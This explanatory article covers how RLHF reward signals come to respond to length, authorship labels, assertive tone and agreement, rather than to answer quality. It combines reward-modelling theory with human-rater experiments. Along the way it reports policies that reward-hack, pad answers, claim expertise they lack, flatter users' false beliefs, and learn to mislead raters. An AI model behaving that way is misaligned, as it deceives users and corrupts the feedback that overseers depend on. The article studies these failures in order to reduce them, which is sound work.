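# Keeping AI training feedback responsive to output quality rather than extrinsic cues

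## How feedback trains a model, and what counts as an extrinsic cue

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its first training, on enormous amounts of existing text, makes it good at imitating people, including their errors and guesses. Developers therefore add a later stage, in which a person or another program judges the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like those judged better more likely. When people do the judging, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Any judgement or score that trains a model in this way is a feedback signal.

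Developers want the feedback signal to depend on the quality of the output: whether the answer is correct, addresses the question, and keeps to the limits the user set. But people may also prefer an answer because it is longer, because it agrees with them, or because they believe an expert wrote it. The training algorithm does not distinguish points given for correctness from points given for flattery, so over many rounds the model shifts toward whatever scored well.

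### The training loop

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, published in 2020, is an early example of the whole training loop on a simple task. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as raters, who read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. OpenAI used these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. The reward model then replaced the raters, since no team of people could score every attempt. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote a summary, received its score and changed slightly, for a million rounds.

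Raters give choices and the reward model gives numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out as the standard form:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A to a given prompt, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself.

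A rater's choice between two answers records little information. According to the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early projects let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer won. The winning answer may also be wrong, since a rater given two wrong answers picks the less wrong one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a larger dataset averages out raters' quirks if these are independent and scatter around a stable preference, but if the quirks share a bias, more data only measures that bias more precisely. They suspect that the strain of distressing annotation work produces a shared bias. That is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias, including a preference for long answers.

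In the last step the policy trains to score well, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The algorithm maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. For each answer y to a prompt,

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

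with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large β keeps the factors close to 1 and the policy close to home; a small β lets small differences in reward decide nearly everything. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum, but it shows which way they push.

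The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement and is reliable only on the sort of text it was trained on. OpenAI varied the strength of the penalty and asked raters to judge the results. More optimisation improved the summaries up to a point, then made them worse. One heavily optimised summary, of a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Raising the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

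A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers to the same prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest reward.

Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sorts the signals into trained reward models, rule-based checks (such as whether the final answer matches the known one) and judges (language models prompted or trained to assess outputs). A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. Some developers replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, and some collect thumbs-up clicks from the public. Developers of large models combine these signals. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a hybrid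 of rule-based rewards, conventional reward models and generative ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but warns that developers often document such practices only in part. All of these signals give the policy a score, and training moves it toward outputs that score well.

### Quality features and extrinsic cues

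A quality feature is a property that makes an output better at its task, such as correctness, relevance or meeting a stated constraint. An extrinsic cue is a property that can change a judgement without making the output better at its task. Extrinsic cues come in three kinds.

Source cues are information about where an output came from, such as the author's name, the author's status, or a label marking the text as AI-written. They are separate from the text, so an experimenter can change a cue without changing the text itself.

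Presentation cues are features of how an output is written, such as needless length, lists, jargon or a confident tone. The opening of an answer can also have too much influence on feedback, which Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data.

Rater-directed cues are agreement with the person judging, or praise of that person, in place of substance. Answering this way is called sycophancy.

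In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) illustrate several of these with one question about the health benefits of regular exercise. They rewrote plain answers, exaggerating one feature in each rewrite. In the jargon version, help with blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". The flattering version opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The list version numbers three benefits that the plain sentence already named. A counterfactual pair is two versions of an output that differ in one chosen feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Much of the evidence on extrinsic cues comes from such pairs.

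The two answers in the list pair differ almost only in format. The answers in the length pair also differ in content, since the plain answer is one short sentence and the long one adds jogging, cycling and a figure of 30 minutes a day. A reader who wanted practical advice could reasonably prefer the long one. It is hard to lengthen a text without adding information, so a preference for the longer version of such a pair may partly be a preference for the added information.

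Developers already try to reduce the effect of some cues by instructing AI judges to ignore them. Lambert reprints one such prompt, which covers the length of the answers, the names of the assistants and the order in which the answers appear. Order can sway a verdict, but a policy cannot learn to produce it, as it can with length, which it fully controls, because order is a property of the comparison rather than of either answer.

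### Why the line depends on the task

Whether a feature is extrinsic depends on the task, so no list of features could settle the question in advance. Numbered steps help a cook keep their place in a recipe, but they would seem cold in a condolence note. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. For that prompt, the initial letters are a quality feature because they meet a stated constraint. Without that constraint, a rater who rewarded them would be responding to an extrinsic cue.

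Tone works the same way. *GLM-5* lists "emotional intelligence" as a training objective alongside correctness and describes using human experts' answers as models of style. This is defensible for a chat assistant, since a frightened user may need a warm answer to take anything in. Agreement is not a fault in itself either. When a user states a true belief, the assistant should confirm it, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief as sycophantic.

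Length is the most awkward case, because longer answers often do contain more. In OpenAI's summarisation project, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the longest length allowed. Raters preferred one large policy's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but only 65% of the time after controlling for length. Length therefore accounted for about a quarter of the policy's margin over an even split. OpenAI points out that how people balance conciseness against coverage depends on what a summary is for. The adjustment doesn't show whether raters were mistaken, because some of those five points may have gone to summaries that covered more of the post and some to summaries that were merely longer.

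### A worked example

Suppose answer A has quality 1.0 and no needless words, while answer B has quality 0.6 and 200 needless words. A reward that didn't depend on length would put A ahead by 0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, B would still win with probability sigmoid(−0.4), or 0.40, because the formula gives the worse answer a substantial chance of winning when the rewards are close.

If the reward also adds 0.5 for every hundred extra words, B's reward rises to 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, against 1.0 for A, and B wins with probability sigmoid(0.6), or 0.65. At this rate, 80 words of padding offset the gap in quality, and every word after that puts B further ahead.

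A rater who picks the padded answer 65% of the time has a noticeable but modest bias. Training does not leave it modest. Imagine a policy that starts out writing A and B equally often and never writes anything else. The formula for the optimum then gives the share of B after training:

| β | Share of B if length earns 0.5 per hundred words | Share of B if length earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
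| 0.5 | 77% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 1.8% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the preference in the data. As the penalty weakens, a mild preference for one answer becomes a near certainty that the policy will write it. In the right-hand column, this is what developers want, because a mild preference for the better answer becomes a policy that hardly ever writes the worse one. Training amplifies whatever the reward contains, and here the weight on length determines which answer is amplified.

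Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. If the same policy writes four answers and the reward model that favors length picks one, the user sees B unless all four are A, so B appears 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Training makes the trait more common exactly when the starting policy's answers with the trait have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than its answers without it. When the penalty is strong, this is equivalent to comparing average rewards. When it is weak, the exponential gives the highest rewards so much weight that a few answers with unusually high rewards can reverse the direction of the change. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting policy shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a policy that almost never gives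 in to a user's false belief has little of that behavior for training to amplify.

A weak penalty can let a rare padded answer become common. If the policy in the example initially writes B, the padded answer, 0.1% of the time, that share stays below 0.2% at β = 1 but rises to 29% at β = 0.1.

### Two questions about stated reasons

Many verdicts now come with a rationale, such as a rater's note or a generative reward model's critique. For example, a generative reward model might pick B and cite B's clearer explanation in its critique. If these rationales were trustworthy, a developer could read them to see whether length had played a part.

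Clarity is a good reason to prefer B if B's explanation is clearer and clarity makes for a better answer to this prompt. An expert can settle both questions by reading the two answers. But reading the critique can't show whether clarity actually led to the verdict. To find that out, someone has to change the answers, for instance by cutting B's 200 extra words and leaving its explanation alone, and see whether the verdict changes. Stated reasons are faithful if they name the features that actually led to the verdict.

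A critique can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It may point to a real error in A even though the judge would have picked B anyway for its length. A critique that cites B's length could faithfully report why the judge picked B, even though length is a bad reason to prefer it.

Ordinary training ensures neither that a judge gives good reasons nor that it decides on them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) divides a generative reward model's output into a critique and the verdict that follows, and notes that the usual methods supervise only the verdict. When a judge chooses between two answers, a worthless critique ends in the right verdict half the time, and training then rewards it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards the judge for sound rationales as well as correct verdicts. Policies trained with that judge gained 7% on creative-writing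 prompts over policies trained with a verdict-only judge. The paper attributes this to hidden constraints in such prompts, like strict word limits, which are easier to dodge under a verdict-only reward. The gain is evidence that teaching a judge to give good reasons is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the judge decides on those reasons, since it could learn to write the reasons an expert would give and still decide by word count.

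## Theory: why a preference does not show what was preferred

A preference dataset records which of two answers a rater preferred, but not why. The reward model has to infer the reason from what the preferred answers have in common, and if they have several things in common, more than one reason will fit the data.

### Two rewards that fit the same data

Suppose that in every training pair one answer is a point better than the other and also a hundred words longer. Let the reward put a weight a on each point of quality and a weight b on each hundred words:

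r = a × quality + b × length

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and here that difference is a + b in every pair. If raters pick the better, longer answer 73% of the time, the fit shows only that a + b = 1. A reward for quality alone (a = 1, b = 0), a reward for length alone (a = 0, b = 1) and a reward that penalises length (a = 3, b = −2) all fit the choices equally well. More pairs of this kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but wouldn't show how it divides between a and b. Held-out pairs of the same kind can't reveal a wrong split either, because all these rewards predict them equally well.

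In such a case, more than one reward function fits the data. A single counterfactual pair is enough to distinguish between them, provided many raters judge it, since one choice is mostly noise. The pair could be an answer and the same answer padded with a hundred words that add nothing. Both versions have the same quality, so their rewards differ only by b. If raters split evenly, b is 0 and a is 1. If 62% of them prefer the padded version, b is 0.5, and half of the apparent preference for quality was actually a preference for length.

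This problem predates language models. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces it to work in 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goal from their behavior. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent that has learned to run right and one that has learned to get the coin play identically until someone moves the coin.

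Quality and length are only partly correlated in real data, so the difficulty of telling which one was preferred is a matter of degree. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured this difficulty on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labeled pairs of answers with a made-up reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new pairs, some with the same correlation as the training data and some in which one answer scored higher on truthfulness and the other on instruction-following.

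| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would notice little. The gap between the columns grows from about five points to ten. Both scores are quality features, but the same thing would happen if one of them were a cue. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, which puts ordinary data near the third row. More data can solve this problem, unlike perfect overlap, though it may take a great deal.

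When preference data fit more than one reward function, chance details of training determine which one a model learns. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times on the same preferences, changing only the random seeds. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

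Averaging reward models, like averaging raters, does not remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces reward hacking, but notes that unbiased models may be hard to build. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every model in the ensemble gave a high rating to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Reward models could easily all learn this error if they were trained on data in which longer answers were preferred.

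### What raters fail to notice

The example above assumed that raters see the whole difference in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and writes the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B as

default + attention × (quality of A − quality of B)

Attention is zero when the rater can't see the difference. The default includes every leaning unrelated to quality, such as a liking for a certain format. In this model, an even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that one contains a serious error nobody noticed.

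Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three terms, however many choices there are. Suppose again that 62% of raters pick a padded answer, which is a log-odds of 0.5. Several situations would produce the same votes. The padded answer could be better by 0.5, and raters saw the difference clearly. The answers could be equally good, and raters lean toward length by 0.5. Or the padded answer could be worse by 1, but raters pick up only 0.3 of that, and a leaning of 0.8 toward length outweighs it.

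The Bradley–Terry model can fit the votes exactly and still include the appeal of a familiar format in the reward. This happens when the format adds a fixed amount to an answer's appeal and raters pay the same attention to every pair.

Uneven attention can distort the reward even when raters have no leanings. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most raters choose correctly in each comparison. For instance, 60% might prefer A to B, 60% A to C, and 88% B to C, perhaps because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The fitted reward still ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

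Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two models. If a single score per model could explain the votes, any circular pattern (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) would come from chance alone. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and inattention is only one possible cause. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people about different prompts can also produce circular patterns.

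### A hidden common cause

Quality and length often go together because both depend on the author's knowledge of the subject, which no dataset records. People who know a subject make fewer errors and have more to say. Quality affects the rater's verdict, but whether length also affects it directly is an open question. Even if it doesn't, longer answers will win more often because their authors tend to know more, and a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws a diagram of similar influences and trains a reward model with the path from cue to reward blocked.

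The way people assemble a dataset can also create a link between an extrinsic cue and a rating. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a dataset limited to films with at least a hundred reviews. If horror films get that many only when they are excellent, but most romantic comedies do, then genre will predict rating within the dataset, whether or not it does elsewhere.

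Veitch and colleagues also gave an early definition, for text, of what a model free of such shortcuts would do. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to a cue if its output stays the same whenever the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. For a reward model this means

r(prompt, answer with the cue) = r(prompt, same answer without it)

for every answer and every value of the cue. The condition concerns individual answers, and it is easy to confuse with a weaker one about averages. Take a reward model that scores correctness and nothing else. Padding an answer leaves its score alone, so the model is invariant to length. Yet if long answers come from people who know more, it will still give long answers higher scores on average. A developer who saw that correlation and trained it away would be removing some of the response to correctness.

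Without counterfactual pairs, nobody can check invariance directly, because each text exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on how the cue and label became linked. In their simplest common-cause case, predictions should have the same distribution at every value of the cue. If selection created the link, that should hold only among texts with the same true label. Enforcing the wrong pattern can make a predictor less invariant. In a test on Amazon reviews, a classifier trained with a penalty that enforced the wrong pattern was more sensitive to swapped adjectives than one trained with no penalty.

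The right pattern is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. The method also assumes that the part of the text the cue doesn't affect is statistically independent of the cue. Veitch and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the method discards useful information when a common cause links the two.

### When quality can be recovered

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which ordinary preference data are enough to predict how raters would choose between answers they haven't seen. The features under study must capture everything that affects the reward, and all combinations of those features must appear in the data. No unrecorded factor can influence both what raters see and what they prefer.

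Preference data may not meet the last two conditions. Complete answers are seldom short, so the data may contain almost no answers that are both complete and brief. Medical experts ask specialist questions, receive answers full of jargon and may well like the jargon, so a reward model can wrongly learn that everyone likes it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of entanglement on a dataset in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When the kind of prompt always matched the rater's goal, the accuracy of all three of their reward models fell to just under 55% on mismatched examples, close to chance. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed in more mismatched examples. They recommend that developers intervene on chosen features when collecting preferences, rather than rely on the pairs users happen to generate.

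*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) relies less on how the data is collected and more on assumptions. Its first theorem covers a cue that the developer can measure, such as length. The paper treats a text as generated by hidden variables, only some of which vary with the cue, and proves that a model fitted to enough text can isolate the ones that don't. A reward model given only those variables is counterfactually invariant to the cue. The variables are recovered as a group, mixed together in a reversible way, so the theorem doesn't show which one is correctness and which is relevance.

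The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- The text preserves all the hidden variables, so no two settings of them produce the same text.
- The cue takes at least two values, and changing it shifts the probability of anything that depends on the cue-related variables.
- The quality variables are statistically independent of the cue.

Real preference data most clearly violate the third assumption. If correct answers tend to be longer, then correctness is not independent of length, and the method will treat correctness as part of the cue and discard it. The diagram with the knowledgeable author shows such a case. The first assumption is also doubtful, since a lucky guess and a well-founded conclusion can read the same.

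Their second theorem relies on differences between raters and does not require measuring the cue. The variables that all raters share can be recovered if each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and if both the texts and the raters' weights vary enough. Identifying these shared variables with quality requires two further assumptions, that every rater responds to every quality variable and that no cue sways all the raters. As Ng and colleagues point out, a cue that everyone responded to would be indistinguishable from quality. If all raters liked long answers, for example, length would be mistaken for quality. Conversely, a single careless rater who never checks facts would remove correctness from the shared set. The weighted sum is also a strong assumption, because the right length differs between a summary and a story.

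The paper's experiments all concern the first theorem. The first used artificial data with known hidden variables, and the recovered block matched the true one with an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The second used questions to which the user had suggested a right or wrong answer. In training, Ng and colleagues attached "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct responses, and in testing they varied how often this pattern held. The third used shoe reviews in which color appeared with praise and size with complaints. The table gives each reward model's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

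| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Earlier causal method | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Once the pattern reversed, the ordinary model did worse than chance and the new method did slightly better than chance. In these datasets, the cue is tied to the right answer during training, which violates the theorem's independence assumption. The results are therefore better evidence that the method is useful than that the theorem applies. The method's accuracy may be modest partly because it discards some information about quality along with the cue.

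Another approach is to collect a different kind of label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both an average reward and its spread. Choices between answers are not enough to determine both, but they are when combined with judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the rater's reason to each choice and reports much less reliance on irrelevant features. This works only if the stated reasons match the rater's actual reasons.

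### Why a careful reader leans on the source

Someone who wants to judge a single text well but cannot check all of it often makes a bigger mistake by ignoring its source than by using the source as a cue.

Let q be the true quality of a text. Before reading, the rater expects quality m from this sort of author, give or take some variation with variance s². Reading then gives an impression x, which equals q plus a random error with variance t². If both the variation and the error follow normal distributions, the most probable value of q is the one that minimises

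(q − m)²/s² + (q − x)²/t²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × x, where w = t²/(s² + t²)

This estimate is also the average of q given everything the rater knows, so no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error. The weight w on the author's reputation grows as inspection gets noisier, and is zero for a rater who can check everything.

In an invented example, a rater inspects two texts, one by an expert and one by an unknown author, and judges the quality of each to be 5 from the text alone. The rater's prior expectation is 7 for such experts and 4 for unknown authors. If the rater's inspection is as uncertain as the prior, each gets half the weight and the estimates are 6.0 and 4.5. If the typical inspection error is half as large, the prior gets a fifth of the weight and the estimates are 5.4 and 4.8. In the first case, ignoring the prior and reporting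 5 for both texts would double the rater's expected squared error.

In hiring, economists call this reasoning statistical discrimination, which is the subject of *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977). *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg) summarises Kenneth Arrow's version, in which equally productive workers can earn different wages if screening is costly and employers expect different productivity from different groups. Similarly, a rule that is accurate on average marks down an unknown author whose text is just as good as the expert's. The defence also requires the expectations to be right, so the formula does not support a rater who overrates experts.

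### Why the same judgement makes a poor training signal

A reader can use everything that comes with a text to estimate how good it is likely to be, but training to improve quality requires knowing how quality would change if the policy changed something. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that data on correlations, however plentiful, cannot in general predict the effect of such a change without causal assumptions. For example, a cardiologist's name is good evidence of a text's quality because the cardiologist's knowledge went into it, but a policy that learns to open with "As a cardiologist" adds the credential without adding the knowledge.

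The less able raters are to check an answer, the stronger the incentive to fake expertise. In the illustration, when the prior gets half the weight, passing for an expert raises the estimate by 1.5 points. Making the answer a full point better raises it by only 0.5 on average, because inspection gets the other half of the weight. Pretending therefore raises the estimate as much as three points of real improvement would. When inspection is sharper and the prior gets a fifth of the weight, pretending raises it only as much as three quarters of a point of real improvement would.

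The policy cannot change a label that a platform attaches to an answer, and if both answers in a pair carry the same label, the label cancels out of the comparison. But if raters saw different labels on different answers, a reward model that reads only the text can still learn to favor phrasing that appeared with the respected labels, and the policy can learn to use that phrasing.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how far to trust a signal that people can inflate. In their model, for example, a search engine ranks websites by a visible feature. Each site inflates the feature in proportion to the weight the engine puts on it, and some sites are better at this than others. In their illustration, the weight that best predicts relevance before anyone games the system is 1. Once sites respond, an engine that keeps re-estimating settles at 0.7,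 the weight that predicts best given the gaming it provokes. The engine would do better to commit to 0.6, even though 0.75 would best fit the data it then receives. Lowering the weight slightly below 0.7 loses almost no accuracy directly, and it reduces gaming, which makes the feature more informative.

Their model loses information because sites inflate the feature by different amounts. If every site inflated it equally, the engine could subtract that amount. A policy in training is a single agent, so the model's numbers don't carry over, but the general result probably does, provided the policy can add the cue more easily to some answers than to others. In their model, the best weight on a feature gets closer to zero as the feature becomes easier to inflate, and a confident tone or a claim of expertise is very easy for a policy to produce. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest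 outputs resembles the engine's repeated re-estimation. It keeps the statistics up to date, but it can still settle on a larger weight for the cue than a developer should want.

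## Experiments on human raters

To find out which features of an answer raters respond to, researchers change one feature and keep the rest fixed. Source cues are the easiest to study this way.

### The same text under different names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known research associate. Each reviewer saw only the laureate's name, only the associate's, or neither. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw the associate's.

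All three groups read the same manuscript, and the name alone moved the rejection rate by 42 points. Giving some weight to a laureate's record may be reasonable, but an author could learn little from such feedback about how to improve the paper.

Most recent experiments vary a less prestigious label, whether a text is attributed to a human or an AI. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident in 99 styles, and the other was by GPT-4. Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

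The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the label's effect. Suppose GPT-4's passage leads by q in perceived quality, and the human label adds c to the score of whichever passage carries it. The correct labels then give q − c = −0.09 and the swapped labels give q + c = 0.47, so q is 0.19 and c is 0.28. The label's effect was therefore about one and a half times that of the perceived difference in quality. The formula predicts that 54.7% of choices would go to GPT-4 without labels, which is close to the observed 55.3%.

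If a tone that a policy could learn also added 0.28 to the reward, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply the policy's odds of using that tone by about 16. Some of the 0.28 may be due to Queneau's fame, though, since the human label named him. Haverals and Martin also tried neutral labels, but only with language models as judges.

A label can also affect how closely people read. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logical accuracy of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope. Each participant saw either a single label on every comment or no labels. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under a human label, 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings.

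Labeling the comments as human-written shrank the rating gap between sound and fallacious ones from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Participants who believed that a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others. Under Xing's model of inattentive raters, this suggests a drop in attention, because a fixed bonus for human authors would have raised the ratings of the sound comments too. A developer couldn't correct such ratings by subtracting the label's average effect, because the raters missed many of the flaws.

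### When the AI label matters

Readers of fiction often rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, using stories and poems mostly written by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to remove the penalty by changing the narrator, giving the program a name and a gender, and presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and a machine, but none of these worked reliably, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

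Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for an AI label when 254 people each read one of two very short stories. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The drop of about 4% from the human label to the AI label is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, so the result doesn't contradict the larger set of experiments. The lower score for unlabeled stories could also be due to chance.

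Labels seem to matter less for informational texts. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who saw an AI label with 391 who saw no source. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 with the label and 5.38 without it, and none of the five measures differed significantly. *Man vs. machine* found that readers in eleven countries did not distrust research blog posts they knew were written by AI. But *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025) found that raters preferred texts labeled as human-written by over 30% across tasks that included news summaries, so subject matter doesn't explain all of the variation in label effects.

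Some null results may come from participants who overlooked the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice regardless of how it was labeled. However, 31% failed a check on whether they remembered the task, which suggests participants paid little attention to the label.

People's stated opinions of a text can also differ from their behavior toward it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found in an experiment with 654 participants that labeling a short story as AI-generated lowered assessments of it, but not the time participants spent reading it or the amount they would pay to finish it. Preference data usually include only the assessment, so a penalty that hardly affects readers' behavior could still affect training.

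### Assertive and friendly answers

Tone is harder to isolate than a label because changing the tone means changing the words. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Assertive answers might contain fewer errors, so the researchers compared the crowdworkers' marks with those of more careful expert annotators. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive, and they gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preferences. This finding is more worrying because researchers have since trained models that became better at misleading raters.

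Other changes of tone may have little effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 people received advice in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to their ratings of quality. Raters may take an assertive tone, but not a friendly one, as a sign that the writer has checked the facts.

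### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked people to choose between a reply that corrected a user's misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. People usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The raters were judging replies to someone else, so they may have made mistakes more because the error was hard to spot than because they enjoyed being agreed with. The paper also found that agreement with the user helped predict choices in a large preference dataset.

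Cheng and colleagues studied people whose own behavior was in question. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the behavior. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

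Participants rated the approving replies higher in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. After reading approving replies, they also said they were more likely to return for advice, but they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined dilemmas, participants gave the higher ratings to advice that contradicted the forum's consensus. No outside group had judged the real conflicts, and some of the participants in that experiment may well have been in the right.

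A rater can mark an answer down because of its source and still be misled by it. In one of the experiments, participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who attributed the same text to an AI, but the supposed author made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a survey of 1,601 people.

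*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for more sycophancy than chatbots already provide. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, participants chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, or went straight to the decision.

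The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased that share to 77%. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later conversation. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. By comparison, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the newer of the two underlying models than the older one. The experiment is good evidence that people don't strongly prefer more sycophancy, but it doesn't show that they dislike sycophancy.

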